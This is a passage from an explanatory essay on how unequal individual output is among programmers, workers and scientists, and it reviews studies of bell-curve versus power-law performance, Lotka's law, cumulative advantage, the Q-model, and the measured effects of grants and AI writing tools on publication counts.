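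The ratio of slowest to fastest also grows with the size of the group, so Prechelt preferred to compare typical members of the slow and fast parts of a group. He collected 1,491 work times from 614 people on 61 software tasks, grouping people separately if they had worked under different conditions. The typical person in the slowest quarter of a group took two to three times as long as the typical person in the fastest quarter. The ratio between the slower and faster halves was usually below 2, but it was larger for writing programs. The standard deviation of work times was about half the mean, close to the 48 percent that Hunter and colleagues found for complex jobs.

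A lognormal curve with that standard deviation fits both findings. Under this curve, the typical member of the fastest quarter is 3.0 times as fast as the typical member of the slowest quarter, and the ratio between the faster and slower halves is 1.9. A tenfold difference can also easily appear.

| People compared | Typical ratio of slowest to fastest |
|---|---|
| 12 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 21 |

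In a group of 100, the slowest person takes about eleven times as long as the fastest, but the fastest is a little over three times as fast as the median. The best programmers could therefore be ten times better than the worst, but the claim that they are ten times better than average would need stronger evidence.

Most of the participants in Prechelt's data were students, who may have had more similar training than working programmers. Some people probably finished early by handing in worse work, which would make them look fast. But Prechelt found no sign that larger tasks produce larger ratios. He also cites a field study by Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, in which 166 professionals from 35 organizations did the same task in their own offices and the ratio between the slower and faster halves was 1.9.

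*Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, published by the software consultancy Construx, still defends the tenfold claim. It says researchers have found differences of that size among programmers with the same experience, and cites the 1968 ratios. Laurent Bossavit argues, according to Communications of the ACM, that the studies behind the claim are poor and that nobody has replicated their results. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reports a ratio of 2.55 between the 75th and 25th percentiles in one set of data, and 3.7 between the 90th and 50th. It concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, which is well below tenfold but more than Prechelt's figures suggest for most tasks.

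### Lasting differences and lucky days

You can't tell from a single task whether a slow programmer is always slow. The programmer may have misread the instructions, or spent a day hunting for a bug that someone else happened to notice immediately. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) describes a small study by Bill Curtis of how long developers took to fix defects. In that study, the same developer's times varied a great deal from one task to another.

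Suppose half of the variance in the logarithm of programmers' times came from lasting differences between programmers and half from luck on the particular task. The typical ratio between the slowest and fastest of 100 programmers would then fall from 11 on one task to about 5 in their long-run averages. The share of variance due to lasting differences therefore matters about as much as whether the observed ratio is 5 or 10, and most of the programming experiments were not designed to measure that share.

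Lasting differences between workers may come from their workplaces rather than their abilities. DeMarco and Lister concluded that organizations differed in performance almost as much as individuals did. A programmer in a quiet office with good tools will consistently look better than an equally skilled one who is interrupted all day. Comparing people at the same firm avoids this problem, so Bishop compared each worker's ratings with those of colleagues in the same job and workplace.

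That method relies on supervisors' ratings, which, like Elo ratings, have no true zero. The ratings are also noisy, correlating at only 0.43 with how well workers do on samples of the actual work. Bishop adds that rating people repeatedly makes the results only slightly more reliable. If a supervisor consistently misjudges a worker, averaging more of that supervisor's ratings will not remove the error.

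Employers do not pay people in proportion to what they produce, so wages are a poor substitute for output records, even though they have a true zero and are recorded for nearly everyone. Schmidt and Hunter put the standard deviation in the dollar value of workers' output at 40 percent of the average salary or more. In a job that pays $40,000, a worker one standard deviation above the mean would be worth at least $32,000 a year more than one a standard deviation below. Bishop found that a new worker who is 50 percent more productive than another hired for the same job typically starts on a wage no more than about 4 percent higher. Similar pay within an occupation is therefore not evidence that the people in it produce similar amounts.

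## Statistical tests of whether performance follows a bell curve or a power law

Psychologists who study work have argued since 2012 about whether performance follows something closer to a bell curve or a power law. The two differ most in how far the very best workers stand above everyone else.

Suppose output follows a bell curve with a coefficient of variation of 32 percent, the figure for jobs of medium complexity. The top 1 percent of people average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so they produce on average 1 + 0.32 × 2.67 = 1.85 times the mean output, or about 1.9 percent of the total.

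Now suppose output follows a power law. The proportion of people who produce more than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest output and α is the *tail index*. A low α means a heavy tail. To be in the top fraction *p*, a person must produce at least *p*^(−1/α) times the minimum. If α is above 1, the average output of everyone over a threshold is always the same multiple of that threshold, so the top group's average exceeds the overall average by this factor too. The group's share of the total is therefore

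share of the top *p* = *p* × *p*^(−1/α) = *p*^(1 − 1/α).

Under a power law with a tail index of 1.5, the top 1 percent produce 0.01^(1/3), or 21.5 percent, of the total, more than eleven times their share under the bell curve.

The two curves differ even more at the extreme. The one-in-a-million person produces 2.5 times as much as the median person on this bell curve, and about 6,300 times as much on the power law. A machine that started at the median and doubled its output every year would pass that person after 16 months on the bell curve and after more than 12 years on the power law.

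Small changes in the tail index also matter. Daniel and Todd report that in fields with heavy-tailed performance, the top 1 percent account for from 4 percent to over 80 percent of the total. Under a power law, a share of 80 percent requires a tail index of about 1.05.

### Counts of articles, awards and goals

Industrial psychologists long assumed that job performance follows a bell curve. Some made supervisors fit their ratings to one, and some advised dropping salespeople from the data if they sold far more than everyone else. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that these practices produce bell curves whatever the true distribution is. They excluded supervisors' ratings and collected 198 samples of countable results, covering 633,263 people across five studies.

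| Group | People | What O'Boyle and Aguinis counted | Samples closer to a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 490,185 | Articles in the top five journals of each field, 2000 to mid-2009 | 54 of 54 |
| Entertainers | 17,750 | Award nominations, best-seller listings, places on critics' lists | 42 of 42 |
| Politicians | 42,745 | Times elected, or time in office | 31 of 42 |
| Athletes, successes | 25,283 | Goals, home runs, tournament wins, medals and similar | 42 of 43 |
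| Athletes, failures | 57,300 | Fielding errors, yellow cards, penalty minutes and similar | 17 of 17 |

They fitted a bell curve and a power law to each sample and compared the fits with a chi-square statistic. This method sorts people into bins, such as one for people with one article and another for people with two, and adds up (observed − expected)² / expected across the bins. A smaller total means a closer fit. The power law had the smaller total in 186 of the 198 samples, or 94 percent.

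The bell curve predicts far too few people in the upper tail. It predicts that about 35 of the 25,006 agricultural researchers would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. It also predicts that 5 of the 3,313 people nominated for a Grammy would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did.

Each of the eleven exceptions among the politicians was a list of one legislature's members at one time, with fewer than 200 people. O'Boyle and Aguinis suggest that elections measure performance too coarsely, because a candidate who wins by 1 percent gets the same credit as one who wins by 25 percent. They add that the most successful members of lower houses may leave for higher office. Sample size may also matter, since a list of 120 people seldom includes anyone extreme enough to rule out a bell curve.

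The chi-square totals make the power law look better than it is. Among researchers, the average was 23,888 for the power law and 44 trillion for the bell curve, a ratio of nearly two billion. Much of that ratio comes from dividing by the number of people the bell curve predicts, which is tiny at the extremes. In the agriculture sample, the bell curve predicts about 16 trillionths of a person above roughly 22 articles, which is eight standard deviations above the mean. A single person there would add more than 60 billion to the total.

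The comparison also shows only which of the two curves is closer to the data. When a curve describes the data well, its chi-square total is usually near the number of bins, so a total of 23,888 also indicates a bad fit.

In O'Boyle and Aguinis's largest study, researchers' output was less concentrated than "power law" may suggest. The median researcher had one article, the 84th percentile three, the 98th eight and the 99.9th 26. The top 1 percent produced 10 percent of the total, which corresponds to a tail index of 2, and the top 5 percent produced 26 percent. O'Boyle and Aguinis associate power laws with the 80/20 rule, under which a fifth of the people produce four fifths of the total. If output had followed a power law that obeyed this rule, the top 5 percent would have produced 66 percent. The study's results don't fit their statement that a small set of people produces the majority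 of output.

### Seven conditions for a fair measure

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the measures themselves may have caused the extreme skew. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before researchers can infer the distribution of job performance from it. The table illustrates what can go wrong with each.

| The measure must | What can go wrong otherwise |
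|---|---|
| Reflect behavior | Sales depend on the territory as well as the salesperson |
| Combine many behaviors | A count of one rare success leaves most people at zero |
| Include the full range of performers | A list of the best thousand hitters omits all the others |
| Include the full range of performance | An award doesn't distinguish adequate work from terrible work |
| Cover a limited period | Long careers produce large totals |
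| Compare similar jobs | Forwards have more chances to score than defenders |
| Be free of distortion by motivation | Workers with a quota may stop once they reach it |

Counts of rare events are skewed even if nobody is better than anyone else. Suppose people in some field win an average of 0.2 awards each, purely by chance. About 82 percent will win none, 16 percent will win one, and fewer than 2 percent will win two or more. The luckiest 1 percent will hold more than 10 percent of all the awards.

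Career totals have a similar problem. If every player scored ten goals a season and a quarter of the players retired after each season, the median player would last three seasons and score 30 goals, while one in a hundred would last at least 17 seasons and score 170 or more. The top-to-median ratio would be nearly six, even though all the players played equally well.

Counting only the best performers also skews the data, because the top end of a bell curve is bunched near the cutoff, with a thin tail to the right. Of the people at least two standard deviations above the mean, 73 percent are within half a standard deviation of that cutoff, and only 6 percent are more than one standard deviation beyond it. In *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think it is*, Marritt regards this as the key demonstration in the reply. The problem affects some of O'Boyle and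 Aguinis's samples, such as the one for baseball pitchers, which covered only the top thousand.

Pooling different jobs has the same effect. If nine tenths of a league's players are defenders who average 2 goals and the rest are forwards who average 15, the overall average is 3.3, and nearly 90 percent of the players are below it. O'Boyle and Aguinis separated hockey players and baseball fielders by position, but their sample of goals in English football combined all 1,521 scorers from 1992 to 2009.

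In one case, the choice of unit could have produced skew. O'Boyle and Aguinis scored college pitchers by dividing one by their earned run average, the number of runs a pitcher allows per nine innings. Pitchers who allow 2, 4 and 6 runs are evenly spaced, but their scores are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17, which puts the best pitcher far ahead of the other two.

Beck and colleagues tested their argument on data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations. In some settings, a measure broke one or more of the conditions and a highly skewed curve fitted better than a bell curve. When the measurement came closer to meeting the conditions, the bell curve fitted better. They concluded that large departures from a bell curve are often an artifact of measurement.

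To rule out career length and differences between organizations, O'Boyle and Aguinis also examined single teams in a single season. The power law fit better than the bell curve for 84 of 94 teams when they counted successes and for 52 of 67 when they counted failures. These samples were small, with 9 to 30 players on each of the 94 teams, and players on one team still differ in position and playing time. O'Boyle and Aguinis noticed that the top performers in their fourth study often had the most failures in the fifth, and wondered whether top performers behave worse. A simpler explanation is that people who play more have more chances both to score and to make errors.

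But chance alone can't explain the whole tail. If the 25,006 agricultural researchers had all been equally likely to publish, with the same average of 1.9 articles among those who published at all, probably none of them would have reached ten. Since 460 did, they must have differed greatly in ability, time, resources or something else that lasts.

Some of the seven conditions also favor a bell curve from the start, because adding up scores for many loosely related behaviors tends to produce one. If the parts of a job multiply together to determine the quality of the finished product, the summed scores can be less skewed than that quality.

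### The reply to the reply

Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, accepted that the two sides were measuring different things. Beck and colleagues had defined performance as behavior at work, but agreed that the results counted in the 2012 study showed "vast departures from normality". Aguinis and colleagues began calling those results "productivity" and kept studying them, because an organization's survival depends on results.

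Aguinis and O'Boyle (2014), in *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations*, had already argued that changes in the nature of work were creating a few stars who contribute a disproportionate share of output. They considered results the best measure of performance when workers already have the necessary skills, results clearly depend on behavior, and there are many good ways to do the job. The second condition is hardest to meet in the fields where the skew is largest. A novelist's sales, for example, depend on the publisher, the reviewers and luck as well as on the novelist's behavior.

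Aguinis and colleagues also asked how heavy the tail of the output distribution is, rather than whether output is normal. They used 229 datasets covering about 625,000 people, this time including sales and manufacturing jobs. They explained the heavy tails by cumulative advantage, in which early success brings opportunities that lead to more success. A football receiver who catches many passes gets more thrown to him, so his lead can grow even if he gets no faster or better at catching.

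As predicted, a power law was more likely in jobs where past success makes further output easier, workers have more autonomy, and the work is more complex. The result for complexity agrees with the wider spread that Hunter and colleagues had found in complex jobs. A power law was less likely where the job limits how much anyone can produce.

### Comparing seven curves

Rejecting the bell curve doesn't establish a power law, because many other curves are also skewed. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared how well seven curves fit 229 samples, apparently the same ones. It sorted the curves into four families and linked each to a process that could produce it.

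| Family | Process | What happens to workers' output |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | Self-organized criticality | A few people have sudden, unpredictable and very large increases |
| Lognormal | Proportionate differentiation | Past output raises future output, so leads grow like compound interest |
| Exponential tail (exponential, or power law with a cutoff) | Incremental differentiation | People add output steadily, but some add it faster |
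| Symmetric or nearly so (normal, Poisson, Weibull) | Homogenization | Something reduces the differences between people |

A common way to compare such curves is the *likelihood ratio*, which doesn't require bins. It is the probability of the observed data if one curve were correct, divided by their probability if the other were. Suppose three workers produce 1, 2 and 6 items. The best-fitting exponential curve makes these data about 1.3 times as probable as the best-fitting bell curve does, which is hardly any evidence for the exponential. If 300 workers had outputs in the same proportions, the ratio would be raised to the 100th power, giving about 600 billion (calculated from the unrounded ratio). A huge ratio therefore shows that the sample is large enough to tell the two curves apart, but the curves may still be quite similar.

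Flexible curves have an advantage when curves are compared by how well they fit the data. In a power law with an exponential cutoff, the number of people at output *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*a*) × *e*^(−λ*x*). Setting λ to zero gives a pure power law, and setting *a* to zero gives an exponential curve, so the combined curve always fits at least as well as either. A fair comparison has to check whether the improvement in fit is larger than an extra parameter would produce by chance.

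The cutoff matters mostly at the top. If λ is 0.01, the ratio of people with 200 items to people with 100 is 2.7 times smaller than under the power law alone, while the ratio of people with 2,000 items to people with 1,000 is 22,000 times smaller. Someone who looked only at people producing fewer than 100 items could easily mistake this curve for a pure power law.

Joo and colleagues concluded that an exponential tail was probably the dominant shape in 75 percent of the samples. The pure power law, the lognormal and the symmetric curves together account for at most the remaining quarter. They acknowledged that this challenges earlier claims that power laws are pervasive, including those Aguinis helped make.

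The change greatly affects the size of the human range. On an exponential curve, the top fraction *p* produces *p* × (1 + ln(1/*p*)) of the total, so the top 1 percent produces 5.6 percent. That is three times their share on the bell curve with a 32 percent spread, but about a quarter of their share on the power law with a tail index of 1.5. The one-in-a-million person produces about 20 times as much as the median, and the machine that doubles its output every year would need a little over four years to go from the median to that level. Power laws with a cutoff can be more concentrated than the exponential curve, depending on where the cutoff falls.

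Joo and colleagues' claims about the underlying processes are less convincing than their ranking of the curves, because the shape of a distribution can rule out some explanations but can't show which process produced it. They attribute exponential tails to workers who accumulate output at different rates. But the career totals of the imaginary players who all score ten goals a season also have an exponential tail, and those players differ only in when they retire.

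### Behavior and results

Beck and colleagues' evidence supports the view that people's behavior at work often varies roughly symmetrically. But ratings have no true zero, so they can't show how many times better one worker is than another, and the best workers could still be much better than average. The shape of the distribution of ratings also depends on how the scale spaces its grades.

A bell curve in ratings may also come from the raters. Chambers (2016), in *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance*, found that managers' ratings best fitted a bell curve, while objective measures and combinations of objective and subjective measures best fitted an exponential curve. This is consistent with O'Boyle and Aguinis's suspicion of ratings, but Chambers's non-rating data included time in a role and time before promotion, and waiting times like these are often skewed for reasons that have little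 to do with how well people work.

Marritt used a simulation to show how random error in ratings can hide the true distribution of ability. In an imaginary population, ability followed a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Each year a firm hired a fifth of 1,000 applicants using an imperfect test, dismissed the lowest-rated 5 percent of its staff, and lost some of its best people to other employers. After five years, the true ability of the staff no longer followed a bell curve. Marritt then added random error with a standard deviation of 14.4, which matches how much real supervisors disagree, and the ratings looked approximately normal again. The simulation shows only that this could happen in a firm, but it means that normal-looking ratings are weak evidence about how ability is distributed among the staff.

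O'Boyle and Aguinis's data support the conclusion that accumulated results are often very unequal, but they can't show that the people with the best results behave very differently from everyone else. Marritt cites a baseball example from Colby Kennedy Nesbitt, who writes about performance at work. Home run totals are heavily skewed, but slugging percentage, the number of bases a player gains per official turn at bat, has a distribution closer to a bell curve. Dividing by opportunities removes the effect of playing time. Results are also more unequal than behavior in chess, where modest differences in average error per move produce very lopsided scores.

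Whether a machine has crossed the human range can therefore depend on the measure used. Thousands of copies of a program that matched the median player on each attempt could together pass every human career total within days. But the program would have to improve to exceed the best person's quality on a single attempt, and career totals don't show by how much.

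## Publication and citation records of scientists

Papers and citations are accumulated results too, and people have counted them for a century. In 1926 Alfred Lotka, better known for a pair of equations about animal populations, tallied how many contributions each author had made to chemistry and physics. For chemistry he used the authors in *Chemical Abstracts* whose names began with A or B, and for physics a table by Felix Auerbach. Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, gives the pattern as

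*x*ⁿ × *y* = constant,

where *y* is the number of authors with *x* contributions. The exponent *n* was 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists. Rounding it to 2 gives *Lotka's law*. For every 100 authors with one paper, there are 25 with two (100/2²), 11 with three (100/3²) and one with ten.

The table applies the law to an imaginary field in which every paper has one author and nobody writes more than 100.

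| Papers per author | Share of authors | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 19% |
| 2 to 4 | 26% | 21% |
| 5 to 9 | 7% | 14% |
| 10 to 24 | 4% | 18% |
| 25 to 100 | 2% | 27% |

The last column depends heavily on the limit of 100. If the limit were 1,000, authors with at least 25 papers would still be only 2.4 percent of all authors but would write half of the papers. With no limit, the average number of papers per author would be infinite. An exact inverse-square law has a tail index of 1, which means a much heavier tail than that of O'Boyle and Aguinis's researchers, whose index is about 2. Lotka fitted his exponents to only the first 30 points on the chemists' graph and the first 17 on the physicists', so the law is least reliable for the most prolific authors.

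Citations are also increasingly concentrated among a small share of scientists. Nielsen and Andersen studied 26 million articles by 4 million authors in the natural, health and agricultural sciences. The most-cited 1 percent of authors received 14 percent of citations in 2000 and 21 percent in 2015, according to Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021). Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, used Google Scholar to compare scientists at the same university. At leading universities such as Princeton and Cambridge, the most-cited tenth of scientists receive about 65 percent of the citations, and the less-cited half receive 3 percent.

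### Shockley's eight abilities

In 1957 William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, studied the entire staff of government, company and university laboratories instead of lists of published authors. Zener's *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968) reports that typically more than a third of the professional staff published nothing over four years, and a very small fraction wrote a major part of the papers. Lotka's law leaves out people with no papers, so it understates how unequal publication output is within a laboratory.

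Shockley found that people's publication rates were roughly lognormal. He explained this by treating output as the product of about eight abilities. A scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and make the changes the journal asks for. The abilities multiply because failure at one step, such as writing up the result, wastes the work done at the others. Someone who is 50 percent better than a colleague at each of these would publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

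How often someone reaches 26 times the median output depends on how strongly the eight abilities are correlated. Suppose that being 50 percent better than the median at one ability puts someone one standard deviation above it. Then about one person in 430 reaches that output if the abilities are unrelated, and about one in six does if people who are good at one are always equally good at the rest.

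Scientists' output can vary widely even if the abilities behind it don't. For card sorting, Wechsler found a ratio of 2.5 between the second and the 999th person in 1,000. If output were the product of eight unrelated abilities that each varied this much, it would differ by a factor of 13 between the same two ranks. If the abilities rose and fell together, the factor would be more than 1,500.

Shockley did not measure the eight abilities, and the lognormal fit can't identify them. Equipment, colleagues and luck would produce the same curve if they multiplied in the same way. The fit also isn't strong evidence against Lotka's power law. Simkin (2021) points out in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* that on logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a parabola, which has an extra parameter and so fits a little better whichever curve is right.

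If a scientist's output is the product of performance at eight steps, a machine could cross the range of human output either quickly or slowly. A 10 percent improvement at every step more than doubles the number of papers. But a machine that cannot recognize a worthwhile result will produce no worthwhile papers, however good it is at the other seven.

### Cumulative advantage

Shockley's account assumes that people differ from the start. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that science can turn small initial differences into large ones. A famous scientist gets more credit than an unknown one for equally good work, which Merton called the *Matthew effect*. Credit also attracts grants, good students and posts at well-equipped universities, all of which help with the next paper. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) recounts Merton's example of the French Academy, which has only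 40 seats. The best person not elected may be as good as some of the members, but election gives the members much higher standing.

In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned cumulative advantage into a mathematical model. In a simple version, all authors are equally good at science, and newcomers write a fixed share of new papers. Each remaining paper goes to an existing author, with a probability proportional to the number of papers that author already has. If newcomers write 30 percent of new papers, 59 percent of authors have only one paper, about as many as under Lotka's law. As the newcomers' share approaches zero, the upper tail of the distribution approaches an inverse square, which Price gives as a limiting case.

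A weakness of Price's model is that its most prolific authors are mainly the ones who started first. Among authors who started at the same time, output roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the top 1 percent would write no more than about 6 percent of the papers. Simkin describes the same fault in an early model of citations, where only old papers became famous. Price's model needs another source of difference to explain why people of the same age have very unequal records.

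Cumulative advantage also implies that scientists who start together should become more unequal in output as they age, because success leads to more success. If each scientist instead published at a fixed rate, inequality in yearly output would stay constant, and inequality in career totals would shrink as good and bad years evened out. Allison and Stewart (1974) tested the prediction in *Productivity Differences Among Scientists*, using survey data on chemists, physicists and mathematicians, and found that output was more unequal in the older groups.

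Their survey compared scientists of different ages at one time, so the older ones may have differed from the younger ones when they entered the field. Allison, Long and Krauze (1982), in *Cumulative Advantage and Inequality in Science*, avoided this problem by following the same biochemists and chemists over time. Inequality in the number of publications grew with age, but inequality in citations to all their earlier work did not. This fits poorly with Merton's account, in which recognition drives the process. Publication counts could also diverge for other reasons, such as some scientists losing interest or moving into administration.

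### Luck and a lasting personal factor

Much of the inequality in citations is between papers by the same person. Frahm and Shepelyansky examined the records of world-leading scientists, including Richard Feynman. On average, the most-cited 1 percent of a scientist's articles received 30 percent of their citations, the most-cited 10 percent received 71 percent, and the least-cited half received 2.7 percent. The average *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when all articles have the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one article has them all, was 0.81. A lognormal distribution with that coefficient gives almost the same shares (32, 72 and 3 percent).

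In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues proposed the *Q-model*, which separates the scientist from the luck of the individual paper. Its equation is

*c*₁₀ = *Q* × *p*,

where *c*₁₀ is the number of citations a paper receives in its first ten years. *Q* is the same for all of one scientist's papers but differs between scientists. *p* is luck, and every paper gets a new value of it from a single lognormal distribution that all scientists share.

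Suppose that the natural logarithm of *p* has a standard deviation of 1, and that Ada's *Q* is twice Ben's. Ada's papers will average twice as many citations as Ben's, but a randomly chosen paper by Ben will have more citations than one by Ada 31 percent of the time. If the logarithm of *Q* has a standard deviation of 0.5 across scientists, *Q* accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the logarithm of a single paper's citations. Averaging those logarithms over 25 papers per scientist removes most of the luck, and *Q* then accounts for 86 percent of the variance in the averages, much as a difference in chess skill is clearer over many moves than in one.

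The model also explains the timing of a scientist's best work. Because luck is independent from paper to paper, the most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of a scientist's papers. Sinatra and colleagues found this pattern in real careers. Scientists tend to have their biggest success in the years when they publish the most, because each paper is another chance. With the same *Q*, and luck that varies as much as in the example, the best of 100 papers would typically have 2.6 times as many citations as the best of ten.

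We can use Frahm and Shepelyansky's figures to estimate how much inequality luck alone could produce. If scientists with identical *Q* each wrote 25 papers, and those papers were as unequally cited as the famous scientists' papers, the coefficient of variation of their total citations would be about 110 percent. That is more than twice the 48 percent that Hunter and colleagues found for output in professional jobs. The luckiest tenth would hold roughly a third of all citations. At the real universities, the top tenth hold about 65 percent, so lasting differences in quality, number of papers, field or age must account for the rest. This estimate probably exaggerates the role of luck, because it counts every difference between one person's papers as luck, including differences in topic, age and co-authors.

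*Q* doesn't separate talent from other causes of success. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) describes it as a parameter that depends only on the success of a person's earlier works, so a good laboratory, a fashionable subject or a well-known name would raise it just as ability would. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) states that the Q-model explains differences between scientists but not how the impact of one scientist's work changes over time. If people have a few unusually good years, a fixed *Q* is only an average over better and worse periods.

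Simkin showed that citation records can make a few scientists look exceptionally talented even when differences in talent play no part. In his simulation, 1,000 equally able scientists publish 25 papers each. Scientists writing new papers copy most of their references from earlier papers, and they are more likely to copy a reference if its author already has many citations. If citations were distributed at random, there would be only a 0.2 percent chance that at least one scientist would have three of the 25 most-cited papers. In Simkin's model, this happened in more than half of the simulations.

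There is evidence that real scientists copy references. Simkin cites his earlier work on misprints that spread from one reference list to the next, which suggested that scientists copy about 80 percent of their citations. A nonexistent paper, which a publisher had invented as a sample reference in a template, collected 400 citations because authors forgot to delete it. It is therefore plausible that part of *Q* comes from reputation. But the simulation reproduces the observed patterns only qualitatively, and although it shows that they could arise without talent, it doesn't rule out that talent contributes to them.

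### Near misses and prizes

Good scientists tend to succeed early, so a correlation between early and late success can't separate the effect of ability from that of cumulative advantage. Several researchers have therefore compared scientists who had similar records until one won something.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists who applied for R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. Reviewers score the applications, and the NIH mostly funds those above a threshold. Wang and colleagues compared 561 applicants just above the threshold with 623 just below. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures, including career length, number of papers and citations.

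Over the next ten years, the narrow winners and near misses who remained active published about the same number of papers, although the winners should have done better if money and recognition compound. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of the near misses' papers were in the top 5 percent by citations for their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers.

Narrowly missing a grant raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points. This could also explain the near misses' later success, if the weaker ones gave up. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing winners with the fewest highly cited papers until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion, and the near misses still did better. The correction isn't conclusive, because scientists counted as active only if they applied for or received another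 NIH grant. Near misses may have applied again mainly when their recent papers were doing well, while winners may have applied regardless.

Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, analyzed 814 finalists for early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council, 408 of whom won. They weighted the winners and losers to match on age, earlier publications, previous funding and other characteristics. Winners later received more research income, but overall they didn't publish significantly more papers or receive significantly more citations. Women who won received more citations than women who lost, but the difference among men was not significant.

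Stavropoulou and Viney also cite Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren's finding that an NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over five years. At that rate, a ten-paper lead would take about $17 million in extra grants, so winning individual grants can't easily explain large differences in publication counts. The finding doesn't show that laboratories could do without money, because many unsuccessful applicants have other funding.

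Researchers can use awards to test the other half of Merton's argument, that fame changes how people receive the same work. Azoulay and colleagues studied scientists appointed as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious position in American biomedical research. They looked only at articles published before the appointment, which the new money and students could not have improved. They paired each article with a very similar one by a scientist who had been a close contender for the position. Citations to the winners' articles rose after the appointment, but the effect was small and brief.

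The boost was larger when readers had less evidence about quality, as with articles in low-impact journals or new areas of science, and when the winner had been less well known. It also looked much larger when Azoulay and colleagues controlled for the quality of the scientist but not of the article. Earlier studies that didn't control for article quality may therefore have overstated the Matthew effect.

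Fame matters more when people know almost nothing else about the work. Azoulay and colleagues describe a study by Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack of proposals for internet standards, some of which had author lists shortened with "et al." Proposals received fewer downloads when the abbreviation happened to hide a well-known name than when it hid an unknown one.

Each of these studies isolates one event, but cumulative advantage is supposed to build up over many. Ten successive advantages of 10 percent would multiply a scientist's output by 2.6. However, the grant studies found little or no effect on the number of papers published by people who stayed in research, which leaves little or nothing to compound. Cumulative advantage seems better able to explain who gets funding and who remains a scientist than why one established scientist publishes ten times as much as another. The studies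 compare people close to a threshold or already near the top of their profession, so they don't show what would happen to someone who never got a laboratory.

### What the counts leave out

Each author of a joint paper usually gets full credit for it in a publication record. Suppose a laboratory head supervises ten researchers, each of whom writes two papers a year and lists the head as the only co-author. The head is credited with 20 papers a year and each researcher with two. This tenfold difference reflects the head's position and perhaps the advice the head gave. Dividing the credit for each paper equally between its authors doesn't change the ratio, since the head then gets ten papers and each researcher gets one.

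Larger teams may also explain the growing concentration of citations. Times Higher Education reports that the top 1 percent's share rose while collaboration increased and papers gained more authors. Nielsen and Andersen therefore calculated the concentration both with full credit for each author and with credit divided among them. Dividing the credit corrects for long author lists, but it doesn't account for who had the idea or did the work.

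Social connections can also affect publication counts. *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (2025) found that, at several computing conferences, a small group of authors published more often than chance would predict. The paper suggests that some of them may belong to a conference's in-crowd, though better work would produce the same pattern.

Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and citation customs differ between fields. Simkin compared a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists with the winners of major prizes. The list included 90 of 97 recent Nobel laureates, but only 45 of them were in the top 6,000. It included only 22 of 60 winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and it omitted Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Still, it included 27 percent of the winners of the Abel Prize, another leading mathematics award, compared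 with less than 1 percent of all mathematicians. An Abel winner was about 30 times as likely as the average mathematician to be listed, so citations do reflect quality to some extent.

### AI tools and the spread of output

AI would change the ratios between scientists' outputs only if it raised some scientists' output by a larger percentage than others'.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analyzed 2.1 million preprints posted to three archives between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained a detector to recognize the vocabulary of AI-written abstracts and treated an author as an AI user from their first flagged paper. After that date, users posted 36 percent more papers than similar non-users in the archive for physics, mathematics and related fields, 53 percent more in biology and 60 percent more in the social sciences.

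The gains were larger for people who probably find it harder to write in English. They ranged across the archives from 43 to 89 percent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24 to 46 percent for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This would narrow the gap in output if the first group had been publishing less because writing was harder for them.

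But the method can show such gains even when an author's productivity hasn't changed, as Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. Suppose a detector flags 30 percent of papers at random, and an author's output varies randomly around a fixed average. The month before the first flag contains no flagged papers by definition, and months with few papers are the most likely to have none. Average output in that month will therefore be only 70 percent of normal. When output returns to normal, the author appears to have become 43 percent more productive (1 divided by 0.7).

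Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis on real data from the first archive and found that output rose by an average of about 43 percent after the first detection. When they replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", the increase was about 45 percent. Random flags produced an increase of 35 percent, and the original detector produced one of 12 percent even on abstracts from before ChatGPT existed. AI may still have raised output, but this design can't show that it did.

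The comparison between groups has the same problem, because the false increase grows with the share of papers the detector flags. If authors in Asia use AI to polish their English more often, the detector will flag more of their papers, and their apparent gain will be larger even if AI doesn't help anyone write more papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) estimates that AI users were 15 percent more productive in 2023 and 36 percent more productive in 2024, but it also inferred AI use from the text.

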